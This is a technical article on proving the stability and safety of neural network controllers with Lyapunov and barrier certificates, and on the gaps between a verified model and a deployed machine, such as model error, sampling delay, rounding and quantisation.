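$$V=0.5x_1^2+2x_1x_2+4.5x_2^2=\tfrac12(x_1+2x_2)^2+2.5x_2^2 .$$

The second form shows that $V$ is positive everywhere except at the target, and the chain rule gives $\dot V=-(x_1^2+x_2^2)$. Both facts hold in the whole plane, so trajectories converge to the target from every starting state, a property called global asymptotic stability. The proof is exact and needs neither a bounded search region nor an excluded neighborhood around the target.

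Now suppose that the safety specification allows only states with $h=x_1-x_2+1\ge 0$. The target has $h=1$, comfortably inside. From $(-2,-1)$, which lies on the edge of the allowed set, the solution is

$$x_1=-(2+4t)e^{-t},\qquad x_2=-e^{-t},\qquad h=1-(1+4t)e^{-t}.$$

| Time | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $V$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 10.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −2.36 | −0.47 | 6.02 | −0.89 |
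| 2.34 | −1.10 | −0.10 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

$V$ decreases the whole time, but the state is outside the allowed set until $t\approx2.34$. If the edge of that set were a wall, the machine would have hit it immediately.

With $x_2=-1$, the trajectory stays in the allowed set only if $x_1$ starts at 0.55 or more, where $h$ is already 2.55, so starting slightly inside the boundary does not prevent a violation. The state $(-2,-1)$ is allowed but belongs to no safe set of this closed loop. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) calls such a state "instantaneously safe". A safety filter could correct the input to prevent the violation, but it can also stop the trajectory from converging.

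### When the same proof gives safety

The sublevel sets of $V$ are ellipses around the target, and no trajectory leaves one. On the ellipse $V=c$, the lowest value of $h$ is $1-\sqrt{5.6\,c}$. This value reaches zero at $c=1/5.6\approx0.179$, where the ellipse touches the edge of the allowed set at about $(-0.79,\,0.21)$. Every trajectory that starts inside this ellipse therefore stays in the allowed set and converges.

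*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, describes this as a general way to construct a safe set: find a region of attraction that lies within the constraints. It also warns that the result may be far smaller than the largest possible safe set, which is certainly true here. The ellipse has an area of about 0.5. The real safe set is unbounded, as a short argument shows. On the edge, where $h=0$, the rate of change is

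$$\dot h=1+4x_2 ,$$

which is non-negative as long as $x_2\ge-\tfrac14$. A trajectory that starts with $x_2\ge-\tfrac14$ keeps that property, because $x_2$ only moves towards zero. So every start with $h\ge0$ and $x_2\ge-\tfrac14$ is safe for ever. That includes $(10,1)$, where $V=74.5$, more than 400 times the certified level.

The choice of Lyapunov function also affects how large a set can be certified as safe. The simpler function $x_1^2+5x_2^2$ also falls along every trajectory of this loop, and its largest sublevel set inside the allowed set has an area of 1.17, more than twice the area for the other function. Both functions prove the same global stability, so a training method that rewards only a large region of attraction does not favor the one that is better for safety. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing a verification box inside the allowed set from the start, because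 any invariant sublevel set that fits in the box is then also safe.

### A falling V does not keep the state in a box

That remedy works only for the invariant sublevel set, not for the whole box. The polynomial system on which Yarbrough and colleagues tested Hyperlyve shows how badly a trajectory can behave elsewhere in the box:

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2 .$$

It has the Lyapunov function $V=\ln(1+x_1^2)+x_2^2$. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) derives

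$$\dot V=-\frac{x_1^2+2x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^2+(x_1-x_1x_2)^2}{1+x_1^2},$$

which is negative everywhere except at the target, so the system is globally asymptotically stable. It also has an explicit solution, which *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives for any starting state. From $(1,10)$ the solution is

$$x_1=e^{-t}\,e^{10(1-e^{-t})},\qquad x_2=10e^{-t}.$$

While $x_2$ is above 1, $x_1$ grows. It peaks at $e^9/10\approx810$ when $x_2$ has fallen to 1, at $t=\ln10\approx2.3$. Over the same period $V$ falls from 100.7 to 14.4, because the logarithmic term in $x_1$ rises much less than the squared term in $x_2$ falls.

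Suppose the allowed set is the square where both variables lie between −10 and 10. The trajectory leaves the square at $t\approx0.3$ and stays outside until $t\approx7.7$, even though $V$ falls everywhere. The largest sublevel set that fits in the square is $V\le\ln101\approx4.6$, which covers about 12 per cent of it. This $V$ proves that the trajectory stays in the square only for starting points in that sublevel set.

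The growth also limits what kind of function can prove global stability. The trajectory from $(1,k)$ reaches $(e^{k-1}/k,\;1)$, so a Lyapunov function must be lower at that distant state than at the start. A polynomial generally fails this condition when $k$ is large, because its value grows exponentially with $k$ at the distant state but only as a power of $k$ at the start. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) reports that no polynomial is a global Lyapunov function for this system. It also cites a theorem by Matthew Peet that, on a bounded region, a polynomial system that converges exponentially near its target does have a polynomial Lyapunov function. A verifier that works on a box can therefore succeed with a function that would fail on the whole plane, and its success does not reveal the excursion to 810.

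### No deadline

Asymptotic stability also does not specify how long convergence takes. The one-dimensional loop $\dot x=-x^3$ is asymptotically stable, but from $x=1$ it takes about 5,000 time units to come within 0.01 of the target and about 500,000 to come within 0.001. A proof of asymptotic stability alone is therefore not enough to show that a controller meets a specification with a deadline.

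Exponential stability supplies the missing bound. It requires constants $M\ge1$ and $\lambda>0$ such that

$$\|x(t)\|\le M e^{-\lambda t}\|x(0)\| .$$

Every asymptotically stable linear loop has this property, including the two-variable example with $V=0.5x_1^2+2x_1x_2+4.5x_2^2$. In that example, $V$ lies between $0.264\|x\|^2$ and $4.74\|x\|^2$ and falls at the rate $\|x\|^2$, which gives $M\approx4.24$ and $\lambda\approx0.106$. The bound then guarantees that a state starting at $(-2,-1)$ is within 0.01 of the target after 65 time units, although it actually takes about 8.

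The constant $M$ is useful for safety because the state never gets farther from the target than $M$ times its starting distance. The nearest edge of the allowed set is 0.707 from the target, so every start within $0.707/4.24\approx0.167$ of the target is safe. This disc lies inside the ellipse already certified by the sublevel set of $V$, so using $V$ directly is better in this case.

Faster convergence does not by itself make a loop safer. Multiplying both right-hand sides of the example by ten makes the loop converge ten times as fast along the same path. From $(-2,-1)$, $h$ still falls to −0.89, now at $t=0.075$.

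### Certificates that let V rise

The stability proofs discussed so far each give at least one invariant set, even if a small one. A more permissive kind of certificate lacks that property but gives a larger region of attraction. Long and colleagues developed it for learned policies, whose value functions are natural candidates for $V$ but often rise for a few steps before they fall. Such a rise is hard to avoid when a policy has to swing up a pendulum with a weak motor.

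Let $x_1,\dots,x_M$ now denote the next $M$ states after $x$. The relaxed condition is

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i)<V(x),\qquad \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\ge1,$$

with non-negative weights $\sigma_i$ that may depend on the state. With $M=1$ it reduces to the ordinary Lyapunov condition. For larger $M$, at least one of the next $M$ values of $V$ must be lower than the present one, because otherwise the weighted average could not be. Moving to that state and repeating the argument gives a sequence of ever lower values, never more than $M$ steps apart. $V$ tends to zero along this sequence, and since the policy and plant cannot change the state too abruptly in $M$ steps, the whole trajectory converges.

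The optimal policy stabilizes the plant $x_{k+1}=2x_k+u_k$ if the discount factor exceeds 1/3. A one-step certificate made from the value function and a quadratic correction proves stability only for discount factors above 0.809. A two-step certificate with weights 1.54 and 0.46 lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

For nonlinear plants, Long and colleagues add a trained correction network to the value function and use a second network to choose the weights. They tested these certificates on policies from three common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, with a horizon of 15 steps for the pendulum and 20 for a pole on a cart. They left PPO out of the cart test because its policy failed to stabilise the pole from some starts. In these tests, the relaxed condition held at every sampled state outside a ball of radius 0.05 for the pendulum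 and 0.5 for the cart. Long and colleagues have no formal proof for these policies, and acknowledge that current verifiers have difficulty handling a learned policy, a learned $V$ and learned weights all at once.

They did obtain formal proofs in a second set of experiments, where they trained small policies together with $V$, fixed the weights in advance and verified the result with α,β-CROWN. The table gives the volume of the certified region for each horizon, estimated from a million random points.

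| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about 10 per cent. This pendulum's motor can exert about eight times gravity's maximum torque on it, so the proof does not cover the task of swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor. Verification also takes longer with more steps because the verifier must bound every intermediate state.

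The larger region gives a weaker safety guarantee because, although it is still a region of attraction, it is no longer necessarily forward invariant. For example, a made-up plant moves from $(a,b)$ to $(4b,0)$ in one step and to $(0,0)$ in the next. With $V=|a|+|b|$ and the weights 0.4 and 1.6, which Long and colleagues used for their two-step pendulum, the weighted average is $0.8|b|$. This is below $V$ everywhere except at the target, so the condition holds. The certified region $V\le1$ contains $(0,1)$, but the next state is $(4,0)$, far outside it.

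The weights limit the size of such an excursion. No term can exceed the sum, so $V(x_i)$ is always below $MV(x)/\sigma_i$. For the three-step pendulum, with weights 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2, this bound allows $V$ to rise up to tenfold in the first step. The verified condition also requires the next $M$ states to lie in the verification box, so the sampled trajectory never leaves the box. But the pendulum's box extends to 12 radians on either side of upright, almost two full turns, so staying inside it is unlikely to satisfy a safety specification.

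An invariant set can be recovered by constructing an ordinary Lyapunov function from the relaxed one. Long and colleagues propose a formula for this, which for two steps is

$$W(x)=V(x)+\beta V(x_1),$$

with $\beta$ less than half the smaller weight. The formula is incorrect. In the made-up plant it permits $\beta=0.1$, and $W$ then rises from 1.4 at $(0,1)$ to 4 at $(4,0)$. The right choice for fixed weights that add up to 2 is half the second weight, here 0.8. The change in $W$ over one step is then $0.2V(x_1)+0.8V(x_2)-V(x)$, which is exactly the quantity that the two-step condition makes negative. A sublevel set of this $W$ is forward invariant if it lies where the condition holds, and it gives safety if it also lies inside the allowed set.

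### Offline proofs that cover safety

Engineers who need safety can also prove it directly. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, start from a set of initial states and a set of unsafe ones and look for a function $B$ with three properties:

- $B\le0$ at every initial state.
- $B>0$ at every unsafe state.
- $\dot B<0$ wherever $B=0$.

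A trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one would have to cross $B=0$ with $B$ increasing, but $B$ is decreasing there. ($B$ has the opposite sign to $h$.) The third property applies only on the boundary, so the verifier can skip the neighbourhood of the target, where Lyapunov conditions are very hard to check. Li and colleagues completed a proof of this type for a thin band around a quadrotor's sublevel set.

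Zhao and colleagues train the policy and the barrier function $B$ together and check the pair with a satisfiability solver. In one example, a car driving at constant speed has to follow a straight line. It starts within 1 unit of the line and about 11 degrees of the right heading, and must never be more than 5 units away or 90 degrees off. The policy has 5 hidden neurons and $B$ has 10. The resulting controllers usually stayed within the safety limits but sometimes had poor stability, so Zhao and colleagues added a stability term to the training loss.

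A barrier function can nevertheless guarantee convergence to the safe set as a whole. If the condition $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$ also holds in a region around the safe set, $h$ rises wherever it is negative in that region, so a state pushed out by noise or a modelling error will return towards the set. Ames and colleagues show that the safe set is then asymptotically stable, and *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) makes explicit that the condition must hold on an open set containing the safe set. Conversely, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that any asymptotically stable set is forward invariant. A stability proof therefore always guarantees safety for the set it proves stable. When that set is a single target state, the guarantee is of little use, because it covers only a plant that is already in that state.

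A single function can also prove both safety and convergence to the target. It must be at most $c$ at every initial state and above $c$ at every forbidden state, and it must keep decreasing as the plant moves until the plant reaches the target. In the two-variable example, $V$ with $c=1/5.6$ meets these conditions when the plant starts inside the ellipse. Researchers call such functions Lyapunov-barrier or reach-while-avoid certificates. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) applies them to policies from reinforcement learning, and *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies them to plants made of several interacting parts. The verification tools overlap with those for Lyapunov functions. For example, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound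 Propagation* (2025) uses the technique behind α,β-CROWN.

Other methods verify an invariant set directly, without a certificate function. For a discrete-time plant, it is enough to prove that every state in the set remains in the set after one step. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, do this for linear plants with ReLU policies. They use mixed-integer programs to compute the furthest that the plant can move in each relevant direction in one step, and to check that the policy respects the input limits. If the set lies within the state constraints, the loop is safe. The same programs, applied over $k$ steps, can show that all trajectories reach a smaller region around the target. Karg and Lucia also modify the trained network so that it acts near the target as a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical linear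 controller known to converge. This gives asymptotic stability without excluding a region around the target from the proof.

Nonlinear plants rarely have box-shaped invariant sets, which are the easiest to verify. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) therefore train an invertible network to change the coordinates until a cube looks invariant, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that it is. Mapping the cube back gives a curved invariant set in the original coordinates. The method leaves the policy unchanged, so a regulator could apply it to a controller that a vendor has submitted. It succeeded for all 45 policies that Song and colleagues trained: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a pole on a cart and 5 for a planar take-off aircraft. The method of Yang and colleagues found no invariant set for any of them, but Song and colleagues had to switch off the adjustments it normally makes to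 the policy during training.

The sets for the aircraft are thin. Their median volume is 0.012, about 0.3 per cent of a box with their median dimensions, so it would be hard to ensure that a real aircraft starts inside one. An invariant set also guarantees safety only if it avoids every forbidden state. Song and colleagues compare their sets with a box of preferred size, and suggest deriving this box from the allowed set when the allowed set is also a box. All 45 sets are wider than the preferred box in at least one direction. For example, the pendulum sets span at least 0.82 radians, while the preferred width is 0.6. If the preferred boxes had been the allowed sets, none of the 45 proofs would have established safety, although a smaller target size in training might have fixed this.

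A policy can also inherit both properties from the controller it imitates. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, begin with a predictive controller that tolerates a bounded error in its control input. At every step it plans a trajectory that ends in a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function and stays clear of the constraints by a margin that grows with each predicted step. The design ensures that if a valid plan exists now, one will exist at the next step for any error within the bound. The constraints therefore hold at every step. The state also converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the disturbances, a property called input-to-state stability.

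It remains to prove that the network stays within the error bound $\varepsilon$ everywhere, not only at its training states. Suppose the error is at most $\varepsilon_D$ at every training state, and that the outputs of the predictive controller and the network change by at most $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{NN}}$ per unit of distance. At a distance $d$ from the nearest training state, the error is then at most

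$$\varepsilon_D+(L_{\mathrm{MPC}}+L_{\mathrm{NN}})\,d .$$

This stays below $\varepsilon$ if every state has a training state within $\delta=(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_D)/(L_{\mathrm{MPC}}+L_{\mathrm{NN}})$.

Alsmeier and colleagues applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations, each of which had to stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. They allowed an input error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range. This gave $\delta\approx0.006$ and required 6.4 million training states. The required number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits small plants. In 100 simulated runs, neither the network nor the predictive controller violated a constraint, and the network's largest error was 0.00086. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 20.7 for the predictive controller.

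The certificate depends on $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated as 3.15 from the slope of the control law at 10,000 states. The slope could be steeper between those states, so the error bound is not fully proved. However, the network fitted its training data better than the design required, and with the achieved training error of 0.0014, the bound of 0.05 would still hold for any $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}$ up to about 4.6.

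Predictive controllers can also switch abruptly between modes as constraints become active, and the argument requires a nearby training state on the same side of any such switch as the current state. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense grid does not ensure this. They assume continuously distributed random noise, so the probability of landing exactly on a switch is zero. Their theorem therefore guarantees safety and stability "almost surely", provided that suitable training states exist for all states not on a switch.

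## From the verified model to the running machine

An offline proof is about a set of equations. It applies to a machine only as far as the machine matches them, and most of the proofs described so far assume that:

- the model's equations of motion are exact
- nothing outside the loop disturbs the plant
- the policy receives the true state
- the policy acts continuously, or at exactly timed steps
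- the computer evaluates the policy in exact arithmetic
- the weights are the ones that the verifier checked.

Every real machine violates some of these assumptions at least slightly. A small violation usually just keeps the plant from settling exactly at its target, but a large one can make it diverge. A proof for the ideal loop does not show how large a violation must be to cause divergence.

### Model error and disturbance

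Suppose a policy pushes the rod back towards upright with 12 N m of torque per radian of lean, plus some damping. If the rod is 1 m long and carries 1 kg, gravity pulls it the other way with about 9.81 N m per radian, so the rod returns to upright. If it carries 1.3 kg, gravity pulls with about 12.75 N m per radian and the rod falls over. The proof for the lighter rod is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the heavier one.

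Engineers usually treat smaller model errors as a disturbance $d$ added to the right-hand side of the equations, like a gust of wind. Asymptotic stability is then too much to ask, because a constant push moves the resting point. The usual replacement is input-to-state stability, which requires

$$\|x(t)\|\le\beta\big(\|x(0)\|,t\big)+\gamma\big(\sup\|d\|\big).$$

The term $\beta$ depends on the starting distance and decays to zero over time, while $\gamma$ grows with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. Shen (2025), in *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, credits the concept to Eduardo Sontag but trains $V$ on recorded data to satisfy only $\dot V\le\varepsilon$ for a positive constant $\varepsilon$. That condition is much weaker because it allows $V$ to rise forever.

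The two-variable loop with $V=0.5x_1^2+2x_1x_2+4.5x_2^2$ shows how to calculate a margin. Without disturbance, $\dot V=-\|x\|^2$. A disturbance adds $\nabla V\cdot d$, and the gradient is never longer than $9.47\|x\|$, so

$$\dot V\le-\|x\|^2+9.47\,\|x\|\,\|d\|.$$

$V$ therefore falls wherever the state is farther than $9.47\|d\|$ from the target. Since $V$ is at most $4.74\|x\|^2$, this includes every state with $V>425\|d\|^2$. The ellipse $V\le0.179$, which guaranteed safety for the undisturbed loop, stays invariant as long as $425\|d\|^2\le0.179$, or $\|d\|\le0.0205$. A slightly larger constant disturbance, pointing almost entirely along $x_2$, pushes some trajectories out of the ellipse.

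The loop itself is less fragile than this suggests. A constant disturbance of 0.0205 moves the resting point by at most 0.087, and the edge of the allowed set is 0.707 away. The set of allowed states with $x_2\ge-0.18$ is invariant under any disturbance up to 0.18, about nine times 0.0205. So the choice of certificate affects the proven margin as well as the size of the safe set.

Margins also depend on how much actuator force remains after countering disturbances. If a steady wind exerts 1 N m in the direction of the lean, the pendulum's 2 N m motor can hold the rod only up to about 6 degrees from upright, instead of 11.5.

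A designer can build the margin into the certificate by requiring $V$ to fall under every disturbance up to a stated bound $\delta(x)$:

$$\nabla V\cdot f(x)+\|\nabla V\|\,\delta(x)<0 .$$

If $\delta$ is positive at the target, this condition must fail close to it, so the proof can show only that the plant ends up nearby. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* trains policies and Lyapunov functions for disturbances bounded in this way, and reports that the requirement makes training and verification much more demanding. To keep verification feasible, it derives bounds on the networks' second and third derivatives and uses them in a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor.

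A certificate can also directly bound the effect of a change in input. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses data to learn a function that bounds how far apart two trajectories of the same plant can remain when their inputs differ. One test compares the current in a DC motor at input voltages of 0.17 and 0.18. The method analyses a given plant and does not yet design a neural controller for it.

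### Sampling and delay

A digital controller measures the state at intervals and holds its input constant in between, which engineers call a zero-order hold. Consider the plant $\dot x=x+u$ with the policy $u=-11x$. In continuous time the closed loop is $\dot x=-10x$, which converges quickly. If the controller holds each input for $T$ seconds, then

$$x(T)=(11-10e^{T})\,x(0).$$

At 10 Hz, each step multiplies the state by −0.05, bringing it close to zero in one step. At 5 Hz the factor is −1.21, so the state alternates in sign and grows. The system is unstable below about 5.5 Hz. A more aggressive policy needs faster sampling. For example, $u=-101x$ converges ten times as fast in continuous time but becomes unstable below about 50 Hz.

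A stability proof for a discrete-time model deals with this only if the model predicts each step correctly. Euler's method, a common approximation, multiplies the current velocity by $T$ and adds the result to the state. For this loop it gives a factor of $1-10T$, which implies stability for any $T$ below 0.2 s. At $T=0.19$ s the predicted factor is −0.9 but the true one is −1.09, so a verifier could correctly prove the approximate model stable while the real plant diverges. Discrete-time proofs also don't cover what happens between samples. Barrier conditions need a similar correction, which *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) derives.

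*Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) gives general limits on the sampling period. If the period is short compared with $1/L$, where $L$ measures how sharply the plant's velocity changes with the state, the state moves only a small fraction of its distance from the target before the next measurement, so the held input is still roughly right.

This reasoning fails if $L$ grows without limit. The policy $u=-x^3$ stabilises the plant $\dot x=u$ from every starting state in continuous time. With a hold, each step multiplies the state by $1-Tx^2$, so the loop converges only from $|x|<\sqrt{2/T}$. At 100 Hz that means $|x|<14.1$, and a state starting at 20 jumps to −60 in one step. Faster sampling enlarges the region, but it remains bounded. Karafyllis and Kravaris note in *Global Stability Results for Systems Under Sampled-Data Control* that a hold may destroy global stability,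 however short the sampling period. Neural certificates usually cover a bounded region, where a short enough period exists but must still be calculated.

Some controllers sample at irregular intervals. An event trigger sends the network a new measurement only after the state has drifted far enough from the last one, which saves communication. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) derives stability conditions for this scheme and for one that calculates the next sampling time in advance. The plant model is linear apart from a bounded uncertainty, so the conditions also cover some model error. The certified region is an ellipsoid whose size depends on the trigger settings, and an optimisation program chooses settings that enlarge it. The paper's example is an inverted pendulum.

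Delay adds to the effect of the hold. If $u=-11x$ acts continuously but on old measurements, the loop tolerates a delay of up to 0.135 s. Sampling at 10 Hz without delay is also fine. But if a 10 Hz controller uses the measurement from one period earlier, the state follows

$$x_{k+1}=1.105\,x_k-1.157\,x_{k-1},$$

which oscillates and grows by about 8 per cent per step. A hold is itself a kind of delay, because by the end of a period the input is based on a measurement one period old. *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System* (2026) therefore includes both effects in its closed-loop model.

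*Nonlinear Stabilization under Sampled and Delayed Measurements* (2010) compensates for the delay with a predictor, which calculates the present state from the old measurement, the model and the inputs already applied. In the 10 Hz example, a perfect predictor would restore the factor of −0.05. However, any model error now also causes an error in the predicted state.

Running a small network adds very little delay. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) timed forty policies on a 128 MHz microcontroller. Each calculation took between 10 and 259 microseconds and varied by less than 25 nanoseconds. Even the slowest policy used less than 3 per cent of its control period. Sensors, communication and state estimation may add far more delay.

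### Estimated states

If the policy receives $x+e$ instead of $x$, the example loop becomes $\dot x=-10x-11e$. With a constant sensor error $e$, the state settles at $-1.1e$. More generally, an estimation error $e$ changes the policy's output by at most $L_\pi\|e\|$, where $L_\pi$ is the steepest slope of the network, so a steep policy can amplify sensor errors.

This calculation needs a bound on $e$. When an estimator reconstructs missing variables from past measurements, its error depends on the plant's earlier motion, so Yang and colleagues' proofs cover both the estimator and the plant. If the noise is random and unbounded, as Gaussian noise is, a rare large error will eventually push the plant out of any bounded set, so a guarantee has to specify a probability and a length of time.

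### Rounding and quantisation

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a verifier's correct result about the ideal network can be false for the deployed one. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0, while $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1. Many verifiers allow for their own rounding and correctly enclose the exact value, but a deployed computer that may perform the additions in any order can still produce a result outside that enclosure.

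To demonstrate the problem, Szász and colleagues added backdoors to a classifier of handwritten digits, using neurons that detect the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One modified network classified 98 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on order. This order-dependent backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, although some orders of addition would trigger it.

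These classifiers were deliberately sabotaged, so the experiment does not show that ordinary controllers misbehave. In an ordinarily trained policy, 32-bit rounding typically changes the output by about a millionth of its size. Because the output varies continuously with the state, this change acts as a disturbance far below the margin of 0.02 in the two-variable example. The rounding error could matter very close to the target, where Lyapunov conditions hold only narrowly. The attack is more worrying when a regulator verifies a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust.

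Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has sabotaged. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images that a verifier only just declared safe, then altered them slightly until rounding changed the label. Most control policies have no jump comparable to a classifier's change of label. The closest equivalent is a network that chooses between discrete commands.

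One response is to verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems written in C. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks, including some trained for cart-pole balancing, formation flight and spacecraft docking. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the problems, an incorrect one on 3 per cent and none on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

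In the same work, verifiers had found that the ideal networks violated 208 properties, and 206 of these also had a reproducible violation in the C version. This suggests that rounding rarely changes the answer for ordinary networks, though these properties concern a network's outputs and not the motion of a closed loop.

Embedded chips often quantise numbers, storing them with far fewer than 32 bits, which has larger effects than 32-bit rounding. Suppose the controller for $\dot x=x+u$ can output $u$ only in multiples of 0.1. Whenever $|x|<0.0045$, the desired input rounds to zero and the unstable plant drifts away from the target. The state may keep returning to a small neighbourhood of the target, but the loop is no longer asymptotically stable.

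Safety checks for neural controllers tend to assume real-valued arithmetic, according to *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems*. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) points out that these checks also mostly run on workstations and servers, whose arithmetic can differ from that of the embedded chip.

If engineers could bound the quantisation error, they could treat it as one more disturbance. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) reports that no generally applicable bound exists, only analyses for particular network designs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) calculates bounds for ReLU networks by tracking rounding and clipping through each layer. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, these bounds were about 70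 to 85 per cent narrower than an earlier tool's when the inputs could vary only slightly, but the earlier tool did better over wider input ranges.

The proof about the loop must then include this bound. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) model this as a game in which the controller chooses actions and an opponent perturbs the sensing, computation and actuation. The safety proof must hold for unlimited time against every perturbation within the stated limits. In *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues account for finite precision while designing controllers for linear plants, so no separate correction is needed.

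Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule are fixed, a verifier that follows them exactly gives valid bounds. A small network running as plain C code on a single processor core, like those of Cao and colleagues, comes close to meeting these conditions. *TorchLean* (2026) instead defines both the network and the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and specifies 32-bit arithmetic explicitly. In one example, an outside program supplies a candidate policy and Lyapunov function, and Lean checks the Lyapunov conditions over regions of states.

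### Changed weights

Engineers often change a network after testing it, by retraining it on new data or compressing it to fit a smaller chip. A proof for the old weights does not cover the new ones. Cao and colleagues point out that statistical guarantees lapse too, so they train small networks from the start instead of compressing large ones. Their finished policies need only 0.5 to 7.5 kB of memory. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) restart verification after every round of retraining and claim the guarantee only for the final policy.

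Repeating a formal proof can take from seconds to days, depending on the plant. The error-tolerant design of Alsmeier and colleagues reduces this work. If a retrained network imitates the same predictive controller, it needs only a new proof that its error stays within the permitted bound. The argument about the plant, including the set of permitted starting states, remains valid.

Another option is to enforce the conditions regardless of the network's weights. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) trains a network to imitate a controller that satisfies stability and safety inequalities at every state. The plain network is fast but loses the guarantees. A version with the inequalities built into its output keeps them but runs about ten times slower. Its guarantees still depend on the plant model in the inequalities.

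### Verified policies on real machines

Curcio et al. and Cao et al. tested neural policies on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor. Both teams used statistical verification, which is also offline but proves much less than a Lyapunov function. A program draws a random starting state from an ellipsoid and a random sequence of disturbances, simulates the loop for a fixed number of steps and checks for violations. On the cart-pole, for example, the cart must stay within 0.35 m of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians of upright. If the program runs enough simulations and none fails, then with 99 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of such scenarios fail.

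If the number of independent simulations is fixed in advance, 459 successes in a row are enough to show with 99% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.99, because $0.99^{459}<0.01$. This number does not depend on how many state variables the plant has, so the method can handle a quadrotor with twelve. But the result does not cover longer runs or other disturbance distributions, and it does not prove convergence.

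Curcio and colleagues train policies with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score better. They enlarge the ellipsoid whenever a policy passes. The final ellipsoids are 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified region for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The two kinds of region differ in much more than size:

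| | Statistically verified region | Mathematically certified region |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Neural policy | Linear controller |
| Model | Nonlinear simulator | Linear approximation, ignoring all other effects |
| Starting states covered | A random sample, with a failure rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence | Every state in the ellipsoid |
| Duration | Fixed number of steps | Unlimited |
| Property | State limits and a minimum total reward | State and input limits, and asymptotic stability |

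The ratios, including the quadrotor's 224, therefore compare regions with different kinds of guarantee. They also exaggerate the difference in width. If they are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximise, both correspond to ellipsoids about 1.57 times as wide in an average direction, because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. On the same reading, 1 per cent of the quadrotor's enlarged region is more than twice the volume of its whole certified region. The statistical guarantee would therefore allow failures from a set that large, although none occurred in the simulations.

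On the real quadrotor, the linear controller failed when a powerful fan blew on the aircraft, despite its mathematical certificate, while the neural policies completed the course. A neural policy trained with noise in its measurements and actions tracked the course most accurately. On the cart-pole, starting 0.28 m from the centre with the fan on, the policy trained with noise settled in 62 steps. The linear controller took 118 steps, and the policy trained without noise took all 1,000 steps of the run.

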